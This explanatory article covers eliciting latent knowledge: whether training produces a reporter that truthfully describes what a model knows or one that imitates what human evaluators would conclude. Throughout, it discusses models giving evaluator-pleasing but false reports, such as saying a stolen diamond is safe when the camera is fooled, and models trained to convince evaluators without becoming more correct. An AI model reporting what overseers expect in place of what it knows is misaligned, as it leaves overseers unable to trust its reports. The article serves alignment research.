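# Training objectives that reward truthful reporting over human imitation

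## Two reporters that fit the same human answers

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an artificial intelligence (AI) system to report what it has worked out about the world, including facts that its developers cannot check. It is part of AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Developers commonly teach a system to answer questions by showing it people's answers, but people can reliably answer only what they can find out. Once the system can work out more than people can, the training examples no longer cover the questions on which its answers would be most useful.

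*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls a fact "latent" for someone who cannot observe it directly. A system may know such a fact because it has an instrument that the questioner lacks. Johann Galle, for example, had a telescope in 1846 when he found Neptune, whose existence and position other astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. A system may also have the same data as the questioner and interpret them better. A drone can stream all its laser scanner readings to a human operator who cannot interpret them, while its software uses those readings to infer the size and distance of surrounding objects.

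A model that learns from human answers can match them either by reporting what it has worked out or by predicting what a person would say. The two methods give the same answers except where the person is wrong or deceived. Much of the research on ELK is about whether developers can change the training objective so that training produces a model that reports rather than one that imitates.

### The SmartVault

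The standard illustration is the SmartVault, from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC). The SmartVault is an imaginary building that guards a diamond. It has too many sensors and moving parts for its owner to operate by hand, so an AI system operates them. The core of this system is a predictor, a neural network that takes in recent camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate some of the forecast videos, and another model learns to predict the ratings. A search through many possible action sequences then picks one whose forecast video is predicted to rate well.

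Nothing in this arrangement refers to the diamond itself. Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, plays a film of the room with the diamond in place, and steals the real one. The forecast video looks perfect, so a plan that lets the thief do this rates as well as a plan that stops him. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a blog post for general readers, uses a similar example in which the thief tapes a photograph over the lens. It draws the same lesson, that a system people reward for a reassuring picture can earn the reward by helping the thief.

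The owner could install more cameras or hire more attentive observers. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but doubt it would work against a sufficiently sophisticated plan, and they dislike having to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from its own security system. They look instead to the predictor's internal state, which must in some form reflect the screen if the predictor correctly forecasts what the camera will show after the screen goes up. An owner who could ask "Is the diamond still there?" and get an answer based on that state could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

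The reporter is the component that answers questions. In the simplest design, it is a second output branch on the predictor's network. It shares all the computation the predictor uses to work out what is going on, but outputs an answer in natural language instead of video. Christiano and colleagues first consider an obvious way to train it. A weak AI runs the vault, so people can follow everything from the footage, including some clumsy attempts at tampering. People answer questions about these episodes, and the reporter learns to match their answers. The hope is that it will still answer well about plans that nobody can follow.

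To make definite what the reporter might have learned, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the humans reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depend on which, with probabilities attached. Someone who observes a few of the variables can compute the probabilities of the others' values. The predictor's net might have one variable for each point in space, recording what is there. The human's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

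The direct translator computes the human's variables from the predictor's. It searches the points in space for the diamond, identifies which of the human's descriptions fits that location, and answers accordingly. The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, then infers what a person would conclude from them. In the vault, they answer as follows.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond still there? | Human simulator: is the diamond still there? |
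|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a screen | The diamond | No | Yes |

In earlier writing, Christiano called the direct translator the "intended model" and the human simulator the "instrumental model". Friedl and colleagues call the human simulator an "evaluation simulator", because the evaluator whose judgments a model learns to reproduce may not be a person.

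### How training chooses between them

Training adjusts the numbers inside a network, its parameters, to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from those in the training data. The usual method, gradient descent, does this in many small steps. Let D be the direct translator, S the human simulator, and L the average loss. If the people who labelled the data made no mistakes and nothing in the data fooled them, D and S give identical answers on every training example, so L(D) = L(S). Adding more examples of the same kind keeps the two losses equal.

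Something other than the data then has to decide. The preference of a training process among models that fit the data equally well is its prior, or inductive bias. Developers can shift this preference by adding a penalty, also called a regulariser, which charges a model for something other than wrong answers:

total loss = L + λR

Here R is the penalty, such as the network's size or the time it takes to answer, and λ is the penalty's weight. When L(D) = L(S), the reporter with the smaller R has the smaller total, so training that minimises the total will select it. One natural choice for R is description length, the number of bits needed to specify a model under a given prior. A model with prior probability P has a description length of −log₂ P bits, so each additional bit halves its prior probability.

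The human simulator and the direct translator behave alike on the training examples, so Christiano and colleagues look for a structural difference. They want a property of the computation that a training objective can always penalise more in the human simulator than in the direct translator.

### Honest answers and truthful answers

Even a perfect direct translator will sometimes be wrong, because the predictor will sometimes be wrong. Friedl and colleagues keep the two kinds of success apart with a pair of definitions. An answer y to a question about some variable Y is truthful if Y really has the value y. It is honest if, on the model's own account of the world and given what it has observed, no other value is more probable:

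Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | observations) for every possible value y′

where Pr stands for the model's own probabilities. Their running example is a model that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and has to say whether the sun was shining, which no instrument recorded. Say the measurements make sunshine 70 per cent probable by the model's lights, and the day was in fact overcast. "Sunny" is then an honest answer and an untruthful one. The definition makes no mention of motives, and a human simulator can fail it without any intention to deceive.

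Honesty is a more reasonable demand than truthfulness, because any model can meet it, whereas a truthful answer may depend on information the model cannot get. Friedl and colleagues prove that in suitable environments, the honest answers of a model with enough information are exactly the truthful ones above a certain level of capability. Rewarding truthful answers in training may still not make a model honest, because the human simulator also answers truthfully on every training example whose label is correct. Another of their theorems shows that, under certain conditions, even perfect labels cannot guarantee an honest model.

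The definition of honesty presupposes that the model has a belief about the variable in question. Friedl and colleagues build this assumption into their mathematics by giving the model's account of the world the same variables as the world itself. Christiano and colleagues want to allow for a network that describes the world in terms very unlike ours, and they don't formally define what it "knows". They consider only clear cases, in which some feature of the network's computation tracks whether the diamond is there and the network's forecasts are right because of that feature. If the reporter still gives the wrong answer, they count the network as having known the right one.

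### Why training might favour imitation

Since both reporters fit the human answers equally well, training could produce either one by chance. Christiano gave two reasons in 2021 to expect the human simulator to be the more likely result.

Imitation may be simpler to specify than direct translation. A predictor that forecasts a world with people in it already needs a good model of how people think and talk. A reporter that can use this model needs little more than a pointer to the part that forecasts what answer a person would enter in the training data. The direct translator needs rules that connect the predictor's internal variables with the words of a natural language, and the meanings of words contain a great deal of detail that can't be summarised briefly. A prior that favours short descriptions could therefore strongly favour imitation. The ARC report's argument depends less on reusing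 the predictor's model of people. The report suggests that a reporter without access to that model could learn its own, and that for a large enough predictor even this could take less specifying than translation. However, a simulator has to carry out a person's reasoning, while a translator can read off a result that already exists, so the balance depends on what each has to compute.

The other reason is that imitation fits the wrong labels too. When annotators make a mistake that a model could have foreseen, the direct translator disagrees with the label and pays for it, while the human simulator reproduces the mistake and pays nothing. Astral Codex Ten puts this in terms of a list of questions about broken mirrors and other superstitions. If a developer marks one false answer as right, the rule "tell the truth" no longer fits the whole list, and the rule "say what the questioner believes"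 still does. In the notation above, L(D) is now larger than L(S), and a penalty rescues the direct translator only if

λ(R(S) − R(D)) > L(D) − L(S)

The penalty would have to favour translation by enough to offset the loss translation incurs on all the predictable errors in the data, so a penalty that penalised both reporters equally would not help.

Christiano and colleagues estimate that if 10,000 examples are enough to learn the direct translator, error rates well below one in 10,000 are harmless. Collecting a billion examples without a single error would require an error rate of about one in a billion. They think even this could be achievable, because annotators can leave out every case they are unsure of, and an AI assistant can point out how they might have been fooled. The loss can also be made more tolerant of errors by penalizing only answers that a person confidently judges worse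 than some alternative. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had described much the same problem earlier, was more worried about data quality. Christiano and colleagues mostly set it aside, arguing that a training process that really favored translation would tolerate some errors anyway, and that without such a preference both reporters would fit even flawless labels equally well. It seems right to work on that preference first, although the billion-example case leaves very little room for optimism about ordinary annotation.

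### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues describe the standard of proof for research on this problem as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a training method. The breaker specifies a situation, including how the predictor works internally and how the humans arrive at their answers, and the builder says which reporter the method should produce there. The breaker then describes a bad reporter that the method could produce instead. The builder may object that the situation is incoherent or that training would not select the bad reporter. If the objection fails, the builder needs a new method. Simply training on easy questions fails in the first round. The breaker describes a predictor and a human with different Bayes nets, and the bad reporter is a human simulator that matches every label.

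The breaker's counterexample must be a case where the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong. A thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake meets these conditions, but a process that replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one by one over many years does not, because people could reasonably disagree about whether it is still the same diamond. The breaker also can't use bizarre reporters, such as one that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana". Christiano and colleagues expect ordinary regularisation to deal with those.

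Christiano and colleagues require a method to work in every situation that is logically consistent and physically possible, "regardless of how likely that is". They fear that a method that works for systems of roughly human ability could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find another. They also find the worst case convenient to study, because they can test many methods on paper in the time one experiment would take.

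A counterexample shows that a training method does not always yield the direct translator, but not how often the method would fail on the networks that people actually train. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible on its face that the plain scheme generalises as hoped. If they had to handle a powerful system at short notice, they would train many reporters with different data and different penalties, even though each would have a known counterexample, and treat a plan as suspect if any reporter reported tampering. A proposal without a known counterexample could still fail, since it has only survived the objections that people have thought of so far. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent.

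### From 2020 to 2026

Christiano and Beth Barnes laid much of the groundwork in 2020 and 2021, including imitative generalisation, a method that searches for the notes that best help a human predict the data and then trains a model to answer as a human with those notes would. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) report followed in December 2021, and in January and February 2022 ARC offered prizes for new algorithms. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The winning proposals avoided the counterexamples ARC had listed up to then, but the same announcement gave further counterexamples to prize-winning approaches. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues gave the question a mathematical form, and in August *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) took up the distinction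 between the direct translator and the human simulator for language models. Its method trains a model under oversight of varying quality and tells the model how good that oversight is, in the hope that it will later answer as it would for an ideal evaluator.

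## Why correct labels do not settle which reporter is learned

Friedl and colleagues proved theorems that give conditions under which training on a person's feedback must produce a human simulator, and others under which it could. In one of their examples, a model reads a snippet of computer code and answers whether it is correct, and a human engineer's verdicts serve as the labels. The engineer is always right about ordinary snippets, but the developers also want to use the model on adversarial snippets, which contain failures too subtle for the engineer to find. On those, a model that has learned to report correctness gives different answers from one that has learned to predict the engineer.

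### Diagrams, capability and training strategies

A causal influence diagram is a Bayes net that includes a decision variable, whose value the model chooses, and a utility variable, which represents the reward. Its other variables are chance variables, whose values come from the world. In the code example, the snippet's correctness Y and the engineer's verdict E are chance variables, the model's answer D is the decision, and the utility U is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. Arrows into D show what the model observes before it answers, and arrows into E show what information the engineer has. If an arrow runs from Y to E, the engineer can see whether the code is correct. Otherwise, correctness is latent for the engineer.

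A model's policy is the probability it gives to each possible answer for each set of observations. A distribution specifies how the chance variables behave, so replacing routine snippets with adversarial ones changes the distribution. Friedl and colleagues call a model robustly capable on a set of distributions if its policy earns the highest possible expected utility under each one. No real network quite meets this standard. Capability also depends on the utility function, so a model can be robustly capable at matching the engineer but poor at finding bugs.

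A training strategy consists of an objective, a procedure for collecting data from the distributions available in training, and an algorithm that trains an initial model on that data. The objective can depend only on variables that the developers observe, so it can't directly reward the right answer about a failure that nobody can find, or the answer that the model believes. A strategy solves ELK if it produces a robustly capable model that answers honestly even about facts the developers can't observe.

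### When honest answers are true

If a snippet contains everything that determines whether the code is correct, exactly one answer is right given what the model sees. Friedl and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 then applies, so the honest answers of a sufficiently capable model are exactly the truthful ones.

The proof builds on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. They proved that a model that does nearly as well as possible across many changes of distribution must have a nearly accurate account of its environment. If the model's expected utility is less than δ below the best possible, its probabilities are wrong by at most Cδ, for some constant C. The true answer has probability 1 given the snippet, so the model gives it at least 1 − Cδ. If Cδ is below one half, the model cannot give any other answer a higher probability.

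If correctness also depended on a software library that the model could not see, even an ideal model's honest answer would sometimes be false. The theorem also requires that the best policy vary with the distribution and that the answer not affect anything else that bears on the reward. The last condition rules out a model whose answer leads the engineer to rewrite the code before grading it.

Theorem 4.1 is about what a capable model believes, but a model may believe one thing and report another. Rewarding true answers makes honesty the best policy while the reward lasts, since a model that is unsure does best by giving the answer it considers most probable. Sealed-bid auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid work on the same principle, because bidders gain nothing by misstating what the object is worth to them. But the auction leaves the bidders' wants unchanged, and the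 auctioneer has to hand over the object each time. A solution to ELK has to keep the model honest in use, when nobody is rewarding its answers, so the training has to shape what the model pursues.

### Two goals with the same training record

Let U be the utility the developers want the model to pursue and Ũ some other utility. The training environment is ambiguous between them if U and Ũ have exactly the same optimal policies under every training distribution. The two diverge substantially if, under some other distribution, every policy optimal for Ũ does very badly by U. Suppose a training strategy may output any model that is robustly capable on the training distributions. By Lemma 1, if the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the strategy may output a model that pursues Ũ outside those distributions.

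The proof takes a model that is optimal for Ũ under every distribution. Because of the ambiguity, this model is also optimal for U throughout training, so the strategy may output it. Under the distribution where the two goals differ, the model performs very badly on U.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where the model stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Collecting the coin and going to that location had earned the same reward in training. In the code example, the corresponding goals are to say whether the code is correct and to say what the engineer would conclude.

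### Mistakes that a model can learn

The next result concerns an engineer who makes mistakes in training. Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable if, for someone who sees what the model sees, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth:

the y that maximises Pr(E = y | observations) ≠ the y that maximises Pr(Y = y | observations)

Suppose the engineer overlooks a certain kind of overflow bug 70 per cent of the time. When a snippet contains this bug, a model matches the label 70 per cent of the time if it answers "correct" and only 30 per cent if it answers "incorrect". More generally, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable model is a dishonest evaluation simulator (Theorem 5.1).

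Friedl and colleagues describe this as a guarantee of undesirable generalisation, but their proof covers only the training distributions. A model that told the truth about everything except overflow bugs would score as well in training as one that simulated the engineer in every respect. They do prove that no honest model can be optimal once the data contains such mistakes.

Mistakes that a model can't predict are less harmful. If the engineer overlooked the overflow bug only 30 per cent of the time, "incorrect" would be both the truth and the best prediction of the label, so an honest model would get as much reward as a simulator. This holds only if the reward is all-or-nothing. Language models commonly learn from a loss that scores probabilities, which is −log₂ p bits when the model gave probability p to the label. A simulator that gives "correct" a probability of 30 per cent then has an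 average loss of about 0.9 bits per snippet, while an honest model that is 99 per cent sure of the bug averages about 2.0. Christiano and colleagues warn that when a model learns to predict human answers, any arbitrariness in those answers gives the simulator an advantage.

Yudkowsky had made an informal version of the argument in Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. One person puts objects in front of an AI system's camera, and another presses a button on seeing a strawberry. The labels come at the end of a causal chain that runs from the strawberry through the second person's eyes and judgment to the button. If that person slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry, a theory of what makes the button go down can explain the label, but a theory of strawberries cannot. Concepts closer to the button can account for everything earlier in the chain, so they fit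 the labels best for a system that understands the whole chain. A system that understands strawberries before it understands people might pass every early test, and the better-fitting concept would become available only after it grows more capable.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. This shows that the training followed the evaluators' judgments, but not whether the systems could tell which answers were wrong.

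*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tests whether describing such errors to the model helps to deal with them. A small language model judged whether a user had solved a one-digit addition problem correctly. Rejecting a wrong sum earned a reward of 1, and accepting one earned s, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 to represent evaluators who were more or less easily swayed. If s is spread evenly over that range, the two responses earn the same on average, so a model that doesn't know s has no incentive to stop agreeing. In nine runs without any description of the evaluator, the false-positive rate averaged 47.9 per cent, almost the same as before training. In nine more runs, each problem came with a description of how suggestible the evaluator was. When the researchers then described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, the average fell to 21.6 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15.8 points.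 The model had learned to use the description in only six of these nine runs. Random descriptions did not help. Developers using this method must say how the evaluator goes wrong, which they can't do for an error that nobody suspects.

### Perfect feedback and the limits of the theorem

Suppose instead that the engineer is right about every snippet in the training data and wrong about some snippets outside it. The training environment is then ambiguous between a utility that rewards the most probable truth and one that rewards agreement with the engineer. The two utilities diverge on adversarial snippets. By Lemma 1, a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable models may therefore output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest model, even though every label was correct (Theorem 5.2).

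The word "may" has no probability attached, so a procedure would satisfy the theorem whether it produced a simulator in one run out of a million or every time. "Indifferent" is also broad, since a strategy is indifferent between two models if, for all the developers know, its algorithm may output either. That premise already contains much of the conclusion, and the proof adds that a simulator is among the models that fit perfectly.

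Friedl and colleagues also state the result more strongly, claiming that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the model's behaviour can guarantee an honest model. Their theorem doesn't quite establish this, because a strategy can depend only on behaviour and still favour some models over others. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites studies in which networks trained by gradient descent fitted simpler functions earlier. If developers knew that this preference for simpler functions always favoured the direct translator, their strategy would no longer be indifferent and the theorem would not apply. They don't know that, and Christiano's argument about the complexity of specifying a translation suggests that simplicity could favour the simulator.

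Theorem 5.2 also does not apply to a penalty on the model's internal computation, because such a penalty can make the algorithm prefer one model over another that gives identical answers in training. The theorem is therefore no evidence against the penalty, though the penalty could still fail by favouring the wrong model.

Other assumptions make the formal problem easier than the real one. People and the model are assumed to use the same variables, which avoids any difficulty in translating between their concepts. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the evaluator reasons from a correct account of the world, which they call overly optimistic. An evaluator with a mistaken account could make more kinds of errors, and a capable model could learn many of them.

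### Labels that the model cannot fault

Christiano had already described the same class of errors in 2021. He aimed for labels with no errors that the model can identify, and did not expect perfect ones. In his example, a person is asked how many chairs are in a room and misses one that is hidden from view. Later, people study the video more carefully, miss the chair again and confirm the wrong count.

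This label favours the simulator only if the model represents both the chair and the fact that people will overlook it. If the model doesn't represent the chair, the direct translator gives the same wrong count and isn't penalised. If the model represents the chair but not why people missed it, the simulator can't predict the mistake and has no advantage.

Christiano proposed having the model produce pairs of answers instead of training it to reproduce people's answers. A pair would enter the training data only if people were confident that one answer was better than the other. Christiano and colleagues turn this into a loss by generating an alternative A′ for each answer A. The loss for A is 1 if a person finds it unambiguously worse than A′, and 0 otherwise.

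For a snippet with a hidden failure, the honest reporter answers "incorrect", while another reporter might answer "correct". An engineer who suspects a trick makes no judgment, so neither answer incurs a loss. The honest answer incurs a loss only if the engineer is confident that the code works. Engineers can often be unsure, provided that enough confident judgments remain to train on.

One difficulty is that few forecasts are unambiguously worse than their alternatives. Suppose the reporter gives the diamond a 10 per cent chance of staying in the vault, and it stays. A 90 per cent forecast looks better in hindsight, but one outcome isn't enough to show that it was. Christiano and colleagues suggest training the reporter on the state the predictor infers after seeing what happened, so that the reporter describes an event instead of forecasting it. Alternatively, they could estimate the probability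 by drawing many samples from the predictor.

Annotators can still be confidently wrong, and the AI assistant that warns them is meant to catch these mistakes. Christiano and colleagues expect this to be fairly easy for a system that can predict events, the truth and people's judgments, because such a system must have a clear model of how people reason. Christiano had also suggested questioning the model about possible errors. People would then only need to recognise its explanation as plausible and withhold their judgment, without having to find the hidden chair themselves. Christiano conceded that his procedure would not penalise a model that invented plausible stories about mistakes nobody made, and he relied on the prior to make such a model less likely.

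Developers could also look for bad labels after training. If a handful of examples determine which of the two reporters is learned, those examples should have an unusually large effect on how the trained reporter answers in confusing situations. Christiano and colleagues suggest tracing this effect through the gradient of the loss, then discarding the influential examples or relabelling them more carefully. Learning from fewer examples would also help, but they warn against achieving this by having the reporter share parameters with the predictor, which could make it easier for the reporter to imitate people.

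Christiano described some of the methods for reducing errors as "more like hopes than algorithms", and the work he and his colleagues published on them in 2021 contains no experiments. Even if all the methods worked, they would only remove the simulator's advantage. A pair that people decline to judge gives the direct translator no credit for being right. Developers also can't settle the matter by adding a more reliable judge, because a simulator can learn to predict that judge too. In the strawberry example, Arbital considers a third person who overrides bad labels, and the AI system models that person as well. Christiano's plan for two labelling processes, one simple and one complex, depends on the complex process being harder to imitate.

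Better labels can at most shrink the loss difference L(D) − L(S) to zero in the earlier inequality for selecting the direct translator. The penalty R(D) still has to be smaller than R(S), and that difference has to come from how the model computes its answers or from its answers to questions that nobody has labelled.

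## What a model must compute to imitate a human

A penalty on the reporter's computation can favour the direct translator only if the human simulator uses more computation to reach the same answer. Christiano and colleagues looked for this extra computation in a test case where the predictor and the people who label its data both reason with Bayes nets, the networks of variables and arrows from the SmartVault example.

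### Filling in the human's net

A program can easily work forwards through a Bayes net, picking values for the variables at the top, then for the variables that depend on them, and so on down to the footage. Working backwards from the footage to its causes can be very hard, because the program has to find the best explanation of what the camera shows. In principle it could list every possible world and compute the probability of each, but a practical system would have to approximate.

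The predictor starts with the first part of the footage and the proposed actions. It uses these to compute the probabilities of all its other variables and forecast the rest of the footage. The person who labels the episode sees the actions and the whole video, including the outcome. They use these to infer the likely values of the variables in their own net, then answer from the few relevant to the question.

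The human simulator repeats this inference in a copy of the human's net, using the predictor's forecast video. The direct translator skips the inference and computes each of the human's variables from variables whose probabilities the predictor has already worked out.

Nobody has a general rule for finding these translation functions. Christiano and colleagues describe the right ones informally. The predictor's net and the human's net both predict well because each corresponds to reality in some way, so a translation should go from the predictor's variables to reality and then to the human's variables. They don't need a general rule because a counterexample requires only one case in which the right translation is obvious.

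Real networks are unlikely to be Bayes nets, and Christiano and colleagues expect them to mix heuristics, deduction and methods that nobody has thought of. They doubt that this messiness would make honest reporting easier, though it might mean that a method fails only at a larger network size. In their simplified example, a method that works for Bayes nets of up to 10⁹ parameters might keep working for a messy network of up to 10¹², because most of the network's parameters would not belong to any single model of the world.

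### The simulator as a formula

Christiano wrote out in 2021 what a human simulator computes:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Here q is the question and ω is the footage. Each s is a history, one complete course of events in human terms, such as "the diamond stayed on its pedestal all night". P gives the probability a person assigns to each history, based on how things usually start out and how they usually change. O(s) is the footage s would produce. So P(s | O(s) = ω) is the probability the person assigns to s after ruling out every history that doesn't fit the footage. Answer turns those probabilities into a reply in natural language.

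The corresponding formula for the direct translator is

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

Primes mark the predictor's own histories, probabilities and account of what the camera would show. The function c converts the predictor's histories into human ones. The translator uses the predictor's inference and converts the result, whereas the simulator infers using the human's P and O.

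The answers can differ. In a small example with invented numbers, the vault's owner considers three histories possible before seeing the outcome.

| History | Owner's probability beforehand | What the camera shows | Owner's probability after seeing a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | 0.90 | The diamond | 0.989 |
| A thief takes it in plain view | 0.09 | An empty pedestal | 0 |
| A thief takes it behind a screen | 0.01 | The diamond | 0.011 |

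The footage shows a diamond, which rules out a theft in plain view. The remaining histories had a combined probability of 0.91, so the owner's probability that the diamond is safe becomes 0.90/0.91, or about 0.989. The human simulator does the same calculation and answers that the diamond is almost certainly still there. The owner can't follow the sequence of door and motor movements, but the predictor has inferred from it, with a probability of, say, 0.99, that a thief will put up a screen. The direct translator converts this into the owner's terms and answers that the diamond is gone.

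In 1,000 episodes with these proportions, the camera would show a diamond at the end of 910, and the diamond would really be there in 900 of those. The simulator's figure of 98.9 per cent is therefore correct for anyone who has only the footage. But the proportions change once a search starts choosing plans based on the footage they produce. If half of the chosen plans involve a screen, the simulator will still give a 98.9 per cent chance that the diamond is safe, although the true figure is 50 per cent.

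The simulator can't avoid this error because it maps the predictor's histories to human ones through the footage, so it gives the same answer for any two histories that look the same on camera. The function c distinguishes a real diamond from a filmed one, provided that the human's net can represent a filmed diamond.

Translation also loses information. If the predictor tracks bacteria but the human has no concept of them, c drops the bacteria, and in the translated account people fall ill at random. Christiano thought this was probably tolerable, because things that people have no concept of matter only when they have consequences that people do understand. An honest reporter could still describe those consequences.

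### Mismatched world-models in the Game of Life

Christiano and colleagues work through a more precise case in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes in steps. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with three live neighbours comes to life, and every other cell is dead at the next step. In the example, this grid is the whole world, and the people who observe it see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block.

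The predictor has learned the rules for cells. Its internal state is a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid, and it makes inferences by discarding histories that don't fit the counts so far. The observers think in terms of a short list of objects. One of these, which they call D, adds five to the count and moves diagonally, and players of the game would recognise it as a glider. When the observers can't make sense of the counts in a region, they call it Active if its count fluctuates and Stable if it doesn't. They also know some rough regularities, such as that an Active region emits a D on 2 per cent of steps and turns Stable on 10 per cent.

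Suppose someone asks how likely a D is to be at a given place and time. The direct translator looks up the pattern of live cells that makes up a D and adds up the probabilities of the predictor's histories that contain the pattern at that place and time. The human simulator converts each history into counts and works out what objects an observer would infer from those counts. It then averages the probability the observer would give to a D at that place and time over all the histories.

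A human simulator and a direct translator give different answers when the cell counts are misleading. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier version of the example, calls changing regions "soup" and unchanging ones "still life". In one case, observers send a glider across an area to check whether it is empty. Soup could deflect the glider, so they protect the glider with thick walls of still life. An adversary then turns part of a wall into soup that regulates its own cell count. The observers' counts stay the same, so a human simulator reports still life, while a direct translator reports soup.

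Christiano and colleagues also use the Game of Life to compare the description length and running time of translation and imitation. If a human object corresponds to a pattern of a million cells, the translator has to store the entire pattern and compare every cell, so its description and running time both grow in proportion to the number of cells. The observers' rules for how the object behaves grow more slowly. The time needed to check an explanation against the counts also grows more slowly, assuming, as Christiano and colleagues do, that observations become coarser as objects become larger. For large enough objects, imitation could therefore be both shorter to specify and faster to run.

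The conclusion about running time depends heavily on the assumption of coarser observations. The comparison also covers only the size of each object, not how many combinations of objects could explain the same counts. An observer who had to search a vast number of combinations could take far longer than the translator takes to match a pattern.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) used the game again in *Finding gliders in the game of life*, where it looked for gliders inside a model by searching for the reason behind particular correlations in the model's output. ARC expected the same method to work for finding a strawberry in a model of quantum field theory.

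### What each reporter has to pay for

Both reporters need some way to turn a filled-in human net into words. Their other costs differ, and each difference suggests a penalty.

| Cost | Direct translator | Human simulator | Penalty it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | Functions that convert the predictor's variables into the human's | The human's net, a method of inference, and a way to extract the footage | Charge for the reporter's size |
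| Inference time | Time to look up and combine results that the predictor already has | A new inference in the human's net for each question | Charge for computing time |
| Parts of the predictor read | Variables for the objects in question, many of which the predictor computes before the footage | The actions and the finished footage | Charge for reading variables that the predictor computes late |
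| Information about people | What their words refer to, and how they would phrase an answer | How they draw conclusions from evidence | Charge for using information about how people reason |

Christiano and colleagues found counterexamples to penalties on size, computing time and late variables, but they considered the one for computing time the least conclusive.

In the formulas, the simulator has to specify P and O, and the translator has to specify c. Christiano and colleagues' first intuition is that c should be shorter, because it only has to define each human concept, not how the concepts relate to one another. The difference should be greatest for a reporter that answers a single question. To say where the diamond is, a translator needs only a few concepts, but a simulator still needs the person's whole net to predict what the person would infer from the footage.

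*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that a model must learn the human's world-model to answer questions in human terms at all, and its own world-model to predict well. Once it has both, imitation needs only a few more bits, while c requires additional bits. This argument is persuasive only if a translator needs the human's rules for how objects behave. In the Game of Life, the translator doesn't need them, since it can recognise a D without knowing how often Active regions emit one.

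Christiano had another reason to expect c to be the longer of the two. People may have arrived at their world-model by something like a search for simple models that predict well. A prior that favours short descriptions would then give the human world-model a fairly high probability, but nothing similar makes a short c likely. He was not very confident in this argument and conceded that c might be simple.

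A translator stops working if the predictor starts to represent diamonds differently, but a simulator gives the same answers with any predictor that forecasts the same footage and represents that footage the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore also considered penalizing reporters that work with many predictors.

Both reporters need information about people. A commenter on *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* pointed out that many different strings of text can correctly answer the same question, and that a model trained on human answers has to choose the wording a person would use. Doing this well requires a fairly good understanding of how people think. A penalty on all information about people would therefore penalise the translator as well, so a useful penalty would have to separate knowledge of how people talk from knowledge of what they would conclude.

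### When the predictor already models people

The Game of Life example places the observers outside the grid, but a predictor for a real vault would have to forecast what guards, thieves and owners do. As Christiano argued, a reporter could then reuse the predictor's model of people instead of specifying its own.

Imitation can become shorter to specify than translation if the reporter can reuse the predictor's model of people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the human's net takes 1,000,000 bits to specify, the translation takes 200,000, and a pointer to the predictor's model of people takes 1,000. A penalty on size then favours translation by 800,000 bits if the reporter has to specify its own model of people, but favours imitation by 199,000 bits if it can use the predictor's.

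Christiano and colleagues think a reporter will almost inevitably borrow the predictor's model of people if developers train the two together. Preventing this would not be enough, because a reporter can also learn its own model of people. They therefore concentrate on the simulator that learns its own model, which they regard as the harder case. It can arise even in a domain where the predictor never has to predict what a person will do.

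The predictor's model of people might also help the translator. A reporter that specifies how people answer questions provides part of a description of those people, so the predictor could be shorter by that amount. In *a problem and three ideas*, Christiano hoped this reduction would offset the length of the translation machinery, and he proposed a model with two output branches to achieve this. Christiano and colleagues later doubted that the reduction would help in general. The translator and the human imitator both fully specify how people answer, so both shorten the predictor's description of people by about the same amount. Any advantage for the translator would have to come from the rest of the predictor.

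### A simulator that does not copy human mistakes

A simulator that copies a person's reasoning also copies its failures, so developers can use those failures to detect it. Christiano and colleagues imagine a trusted person who operates the vault by hand and tries to fool an observer. The camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. The observer checks for numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. If the operator supplies the labels, a reporter that imitates the observer gets this episode wrong, unlike the direct translator.

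However, training could also produce a reporter that does the best inference it can in the human's net, without copying how the observer reasoned. This reporter would systematically check for all hundred vulnerabilities and find number 9. It would fail only on tampering that the predictor had also failed to recognise. The direct translator would be wrong there too, so the operator's labels would give it no advantage.

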